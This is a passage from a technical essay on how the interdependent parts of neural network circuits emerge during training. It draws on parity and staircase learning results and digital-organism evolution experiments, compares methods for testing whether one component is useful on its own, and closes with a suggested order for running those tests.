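Setting hidden bits to $+1$ makes $x_2$ look useful on its own, when it only reduces the damage done by a false value of $x_1$. Copying hidden bits from a random input gives $x_2$ no value, which is correct, but doubles the measured value of $x_1$. Averaging the network's output over all values of the hidden bits gives the correct losses.

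### How networks learn parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) show in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that gradient descent can learn parity, which it could not do if every part had to lower the loss on its own. They trained 15 configurations of small networks on problems with 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four determined the answer. With a suitable learning rate, every configuration reached perfect accuracy in at least a fifth of its 25 random trials. In most of them, the error stayed near chance for a long time and then fell abruptly.

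Two results suggest that the networks did not find the right bits by random search. Random search should sometimes succeed early by luck, but no run did in a million trials. The time a run took also depended mostly on its initial weights, not on which examples it saw.

Barak and colleagues explain the success by a small bias in the gradient. Take a single neuron that adds up five bits, each with a weight of 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The label is $y = x_1x_2$, and the loss is $-y$ times the output. The push on the weight of bit $i$ is the average of

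$$y\,x_i \quad \text{if the sum is positive, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For $x_1$, the product $y\,x_1$ equals $x_2$ because $x_1^2 = 1$. When the sum of all five bits is positive, $x_2$ is more often $+1$ than $-1$, and the push is $+3/16$. For the irrelevant bit $x_3$, the product is $x_1x_2x_3$, which is less closely related to the sum, and the push is $-1/16$. The relevant weights therefore grow and the irrelevant ones shrink, even though no single bit predicts the label.

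The push on the weight of $x_1$ depends on the neuron also reading $x_2$. If all the other weights were zero, that push would be zero too, so this is joint emergence. (A single neuron of this kind can't compute parity, but a wider network can combine several.)

Barak and colleagues follow the whole process mathematically in a network that multiplies $k$ sums, each over its own block of bits. One bit in each block is relevant, and the average push on its weight is the product of the weights on the relevant bits in the other blocks. This is therefore the product model with $k$ parts and no upper limit on their size.

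Suppose there are three blocks of 100 bits and all the weights start at 1. The relevant weights then grow as $1/(1-t)$ and become infinite at time 1. For about two thirds of that time, the error stays above 49 per cent, because the 99 irrelevant bits in each block drown out the relevant one. The whole network's average loss still falls at every step, as gradient descent leads us to expect, from $-1$ to about $-27$ by the end of this period. But the output for a single example is typically around 1,100 in size, so even an average over a thousand examples would barely show the fall.

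In two of the configurations, both wide networks whose neurons raise their input to the $k$th power, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau. The bits still had no value on their own, so a smooth learning curve doesn't show that the parts of a circuit were useful separately.

Barak and colleagues also describe a parity task on which a deep network trained as a whole reached nearly perfect accuracy, while training its layers one after another did no better than guessing. Unlike training all the layers together, training them in sequence requires each new layer to be useful before the next one has learned anything.

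### What the staircase adds

Learning the parity of $k$ relevant bits out of $n$ becomes very slow as $k$ grows. Barak and colleagues found that on small problems the number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$. If the number of steps were proportional to $n^k$, increasing $k$ from 3 to 10 with $n = 30$ would multiply it by about 22 billion.

Abbe and colleagues tested this harder case by training a five-layer network on 30 bits, once with the product of ten of them as the target and once with the ten-step staircase that ends in the same product. With the same architecture and training settings, the network learned the staircase almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the single product. On the staircase, its output came to reflect the terms in order of size, from $x_1$ to the product of all ten bits.

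They also proved that a somewhat different network can learn staircase functions efficiently when training adjusts one neuron at a time, layer by layer, and holds the rest fixed. This kind of training failed on the parity task of Barak and colleagues, but it works on staircases because each stage improves the predictions once the earlier stages have been learned.

Together, the results suggest that intermediate rewards matter more as the number of mutually dependent parts grows. Two or three such parts can emerge together, but a network may never find a solution that needs ten in practice unless some smaller combination also lowers the loss. The induction circuit has three main interacting subcircuits, so its size alone doesn't rule out that they emerge together. This comparison is rough, because a transformer doesn't have to pick out three bits from a long list, and its parts may be easier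 or harder to find.

### Why the order of appearance is weak evidence

The network learns the staircase terms one after another, and here we know that the smaller terms help it learn the larger ones. But terms can also appear in the same sequence when none depends on another.

*Physics of Skill Learning* describes two experiments with a two-layer network. In the first, the network learned two unrelated parity tasks, $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$, with the second appearing a tenth as often as the first. The rarer task began to improve rapidly only after the network had finished learning the common one. In the second experiment, three tasks were equally frequent, and the third, $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, was the product of the first two. It also began to improve just after the network had learned the others. A researcher who saw only the learning curves might infer in both cases that the later task depended on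 the earlier ones, even though the tasks in the first experiment were unrelated.

The paper attributes the delay in the first experiment to the common and rare tasks competing over the direction of each update. An optimiser that uses only the sign of the gradient moves every weight by the same amount. If the common task pushes a weight with a strength of $+1$ and the rare one with $-0.1$, the weight moves in the common task's direction. The rare task affects the direction only when the common one is almost learned and its gradient has shrunk. The timing also depends on the optimiser. In a simplified model with the sign-based optimiser, a rare task took at most about twice as long as a common one. With plain gradient descent, the time grew in proportion to how rare the task was.

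To test whether the third task's dependence on the earlier ones mattered in the other experiment, the researchers replaced it with $x_5x_6x_7x_8$, the same kind of problem but with bits that don't appear in the other tasks. The network learned this version much later, which shows that the earlier tasks sped up learning of the original but doesn't show that the network needed them.

An even simpler case needs no competition. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, represent each skill as a product of two weights, so that skill $k$ has strength $a_kb_k$, and let the skills learn independently. If the full strength is 1, it grows as

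$$a_kb_k = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)e^{-2\eta p_k t}},$$

where $r$ is the starting strength, $p_k$ is the frequency of the skill, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $t$ is time. With $r = 0.01$ and $\eta = 1$, a skill with a frequency of 0.5 reaches half its full strength at time 4.6. A skill with a frequency of 0.25 is then at 9 per cent and doesn't reach half strength until time 9.2. After fitting one extra parameter to a single skill, Nam and colleagues could predict when a two-layer network would learn several parity tasks, without assuming any dependence between them.

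A head start can also make one part of a circuit develop before another, even when the earlier part has no stand-alone value, as with $a$ in the product model. When that model starts at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.01$, training ends with $a$ at 1.06 and $b$ at 0.94, so $a$ starts at 47 per cent of its final size and $b$ at 1 per cent. Then $a$ reaches half its final size at time 0.36, and $b$ does so at 0.96. The gap of 0.60 is almost the same as the 0.64 in the own-use model, where the corresponding times are 0.62 and 1.26.

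Progress measures can't remove this ambiguity. Gu and colleagues define one as any function of the weights and the training step from which we can tell whether a phenomenon has occurred, so the measured quantity doesn't have to lower the loss. For example, Barak and colleagues found that the largest change in any weight since the start of training rises during the parity plateau and distinguishes learning parity from training on noise. This quantity correctly indicates progress, but it would be a false positive in a test of whether a part lowers the loss on its own.

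### Complete histories of digital organisms

In evolution experiments with computer programs, researchers can record every ancestor and repeat the history with different rewards. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used self-copying programs that compete for processing time. Each program is a sequence of instructions, and copying errors change, add or delete instructions. Programs run faster if they perform logic functions on their inputs.

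The hardest function was EQU, which compares two strings of 32 bits and outputs 1 at each position where they match. Programs had only one logic instruction, and computing EQU required using it at least five times and moving the intermediate results around correctly. Eight simpler functions earned smaller rewards. The ancestor could copy itself but performed none of the nine functions.

In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, the final dominant program was 344 mutational steps from the ancestor, and EQU first appeared at step 111. They measured the reproductive success of every program along this line. Of the first 111 steps, 45 were beneficial, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful.

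One of the harmful steps came immediately before EQU. It disabled a simpler function and cut the program's success by more than half. When Lenski and colleagues reversed this mutation in the first program that performed EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU. So the mutation was necessary for EQU in that program, although it had been harmful when it arose. Of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, five had a harmful step immediately before it, and reversing that step destroyed EQU in three.

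They also replaced each of the 60 instructions in the first EQU program, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. In 35 cases, the program could no longer perform EQU. The program's history shows that some of these 35 instructions were useful before all of them were present, since 22 were also necessary for simpler functions and the program's ancestors had gained rewards from such functions. The replacement results alone might suggest that all 35 had to come together before any was useful.

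Removing instructions one at a time can also miss important ones. One evolved program seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, two fewer than the shortest program the researchers could write by hand. The count was too low because the program contained duplicates that could replace each other, as backup heads do in a language model.

To test whether the simpler rewards mattered, Lenski and colleagues repeated the experiment with some or all of them removed:

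| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The 360 populations covered 36 combinations of missing rewards, with ten populations each. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, so no single simpler function or pair of them was necessary. When none of the simpler functions was rewarded, EQU did not evolve in any of the 50 populations, even though these populations produced more programs on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million).

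If part of a network could be useful on its own in several ways, changing the training data to remove the reward for one use at a time may suggest that none of them matters. The researcher should also remove the reward for all the known uses at once.

The result for EQU doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because a program received no reward for EQU if even one bit of its output was wrong. A half-formed circuit in a network can lower the loss very slightly, and gradient descent can follow that improvement. The EQU experiment shows how useful intermediates can lead to a complex function when there is no partial credit for the function itself. Parity shows that a network can learn without useful intermediates when there are few parts, because the gradient provides a little partial credit.

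### What each method gets right

The table compares the methods on detecting whether part A is useful without its partner, B. A is useful on its own in the own-use model but not in the product model. A false positive is therefore a result that shows stand-alone value in the product model, and a false negative is one that misses it in the own-use model.

| Method | Question it answers | Product model | Own-use model | Typical false positive | Typical false negative | Cost |
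|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress measures | When did each part form? | A and B together from equal starts; A first if it has a head start | A first | A starts larger or learns faster | Checkpoints are too far apart | One evaluation per checkpoint |
| Removing A | Does the model depend on A now? | Yes | Yes | A helps only through B | A backup replaces A | Two evaluations |
| Four-way comparison | Does A lower the loss without B? | No | Yes | The replacement leaves traces of B or adds false information | The test uses only the circuit's task | Four evaluations |
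| Transplanting mature A, with B removed | Could an earlier model have used A alone? | No | Yes | Part of B remains | The early model can't read A's output | Several evaluations |
| Loss change allocation | Which weight changes lowered the loss? | Credits A and B equally from equal starts | Credits mostly A | A gets credit earned with B's help | Helpful and harmful changes cancel | Gradients throughout training |
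| Supplying B during training | How does A learn with a perfect partner? | Smoothly | Smoothly | A's growth looks independent | The clamp also blocks A's own use | One run, often short |
| Withholding B during training | Does A form without B? | No | Yes | Another component replaces B | The run is too short or damages A's own use | One full run |
| Suppressing A during training | Does B need A? | Yes | Yes | B's failure looks like proof of A's own use | Not a direct test | One full run |
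| Removing the circuit's reward from the data | Does A form without that reward? | No | Yes | The new data rewards A in another way | The change also removes A's own use | One full run and a random control |

The four-way comparison, the transplant with B removed, the run without B and the change to the data all give the correct answer in both models, and also in the product model with a head start, where $a$ begins at 0.5. In that case, the researcher has to check whether $a$ grows, not just whether it is large. Progress measures give the wrong answer there, and the remaining methods test something different.

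The methods look better on these models than they are, because a researcher can remove a part exactly and measure the loss without noise. So we can't infer from the correct answers how often the methods would be right in a language model, where all the errors in the table can occur.

Another known case shows why faster learning with a supplied part is poor evidence that other parts depend on it. Lee, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2024), in *Why Do Animals Need Shaping?*, study a task in which a network makes yes-or-no choices by adding the outputs of several simpler skills. They show theoretically that learning the skills separately first can make training faster and more robust. But with two equally important skills, the best error rate is 50 per cent with neither, 25 per cent with either one and 0 with both, so each skill lowers the error by 25 percentage points whether or not the other is present.

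Another explanation for the speed-up is that skills learned beforehand make the network succeed more often, which gives it more opportunities to learn. The network updates its weights only after getting every choice in an episode right, so its first successes are rare. In Lee and colleagues' approximation, the time to learn one skill is proportional to $2^{T-2}/(T-2)$, where $T$ is the number of choices in an episode. Going from 8 choices to 12 makes learning take almost ten times as long.

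### A working order

It makes sense to start with the cheap tests on saved checkpoints and retrain only if they leave the question open.

1. **Test the procedure on parity and a staircase.** Train a small network on $x_1x_2$ and another on $x_1 + x_1x_2$, then apply the planned ablation. If it doesn't recover the known pattern of losses, stop and correct it before studying a real circuit.

2. **Follow both parts through training.** Progress measures show which checkpoints to examine. If B was already working when A began to grow, A had a partner from the beginning and its growth needs no special explanation. The question is then how B formed, and the later steps should test B instead. If A came first or both grew together, continue with A.

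3. **Make the four-way comparison before and during the circuit's formation.** Measure the loss on all kinds of training text, use two replacement values and compare A with similar components outside the circuit. Stop if A clearly lowers the loss without B in each of at least five training runs. That is enough to show stand-alone value, although it doesn't show that this value was what made A grow. If A has no effect, continue, because A may still have been too weak to help.

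4. **Transplant the mature part.** Put A into an early checkpoint from the same run and remove B. A clear fall in the loss shows that the early model could have used A alone. Stop here if that was the question. A failed transplant doesn't justify stopping, because the early model may be unable to read A's output.

5. **Retrain without the circuit's reward.** Change the data, and train the random control as well. Stop if A forms on its usual schedule in at least five runs and removing it raises the loss on text that the change didn't affect. A's own use is then sufficient to build it. If A forms much later than usual, its own use may be real but too weak to explain the original history.

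6. **Withhold the partner, then supply it.** If A failed to form in step 5, train with B absent for at least as long as the circuit normally takes, and then with B working from the start. Stop if A stays absent without B but forms quickly with it, provided that controls rule out general damage. This is good evidence that A's growth depended on B. If A forms without B but failed to form when the data changed, the new data probably removed A's own use too. If A fails even with B supplied, the clamp may be blocking A, and neither run can settle the question.

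Steps 3 and 4 take only a few evaluations per checkpoint, but a general claim requires several training runs, and published checkpoints often come from only one. Retraining takes far more computation. Şahin and colleagues needed 576 GPU-hours for each one-billion-parameter model, so five runs in each of five conditions (normal training, changed data, the random control, B withheld and B supplied) would take 14,400 GPU-hours. For most circuits, it is better to retrain the smallest model that forms the circuit and use the checkpoint tests to see whether the large model behaves the same way.
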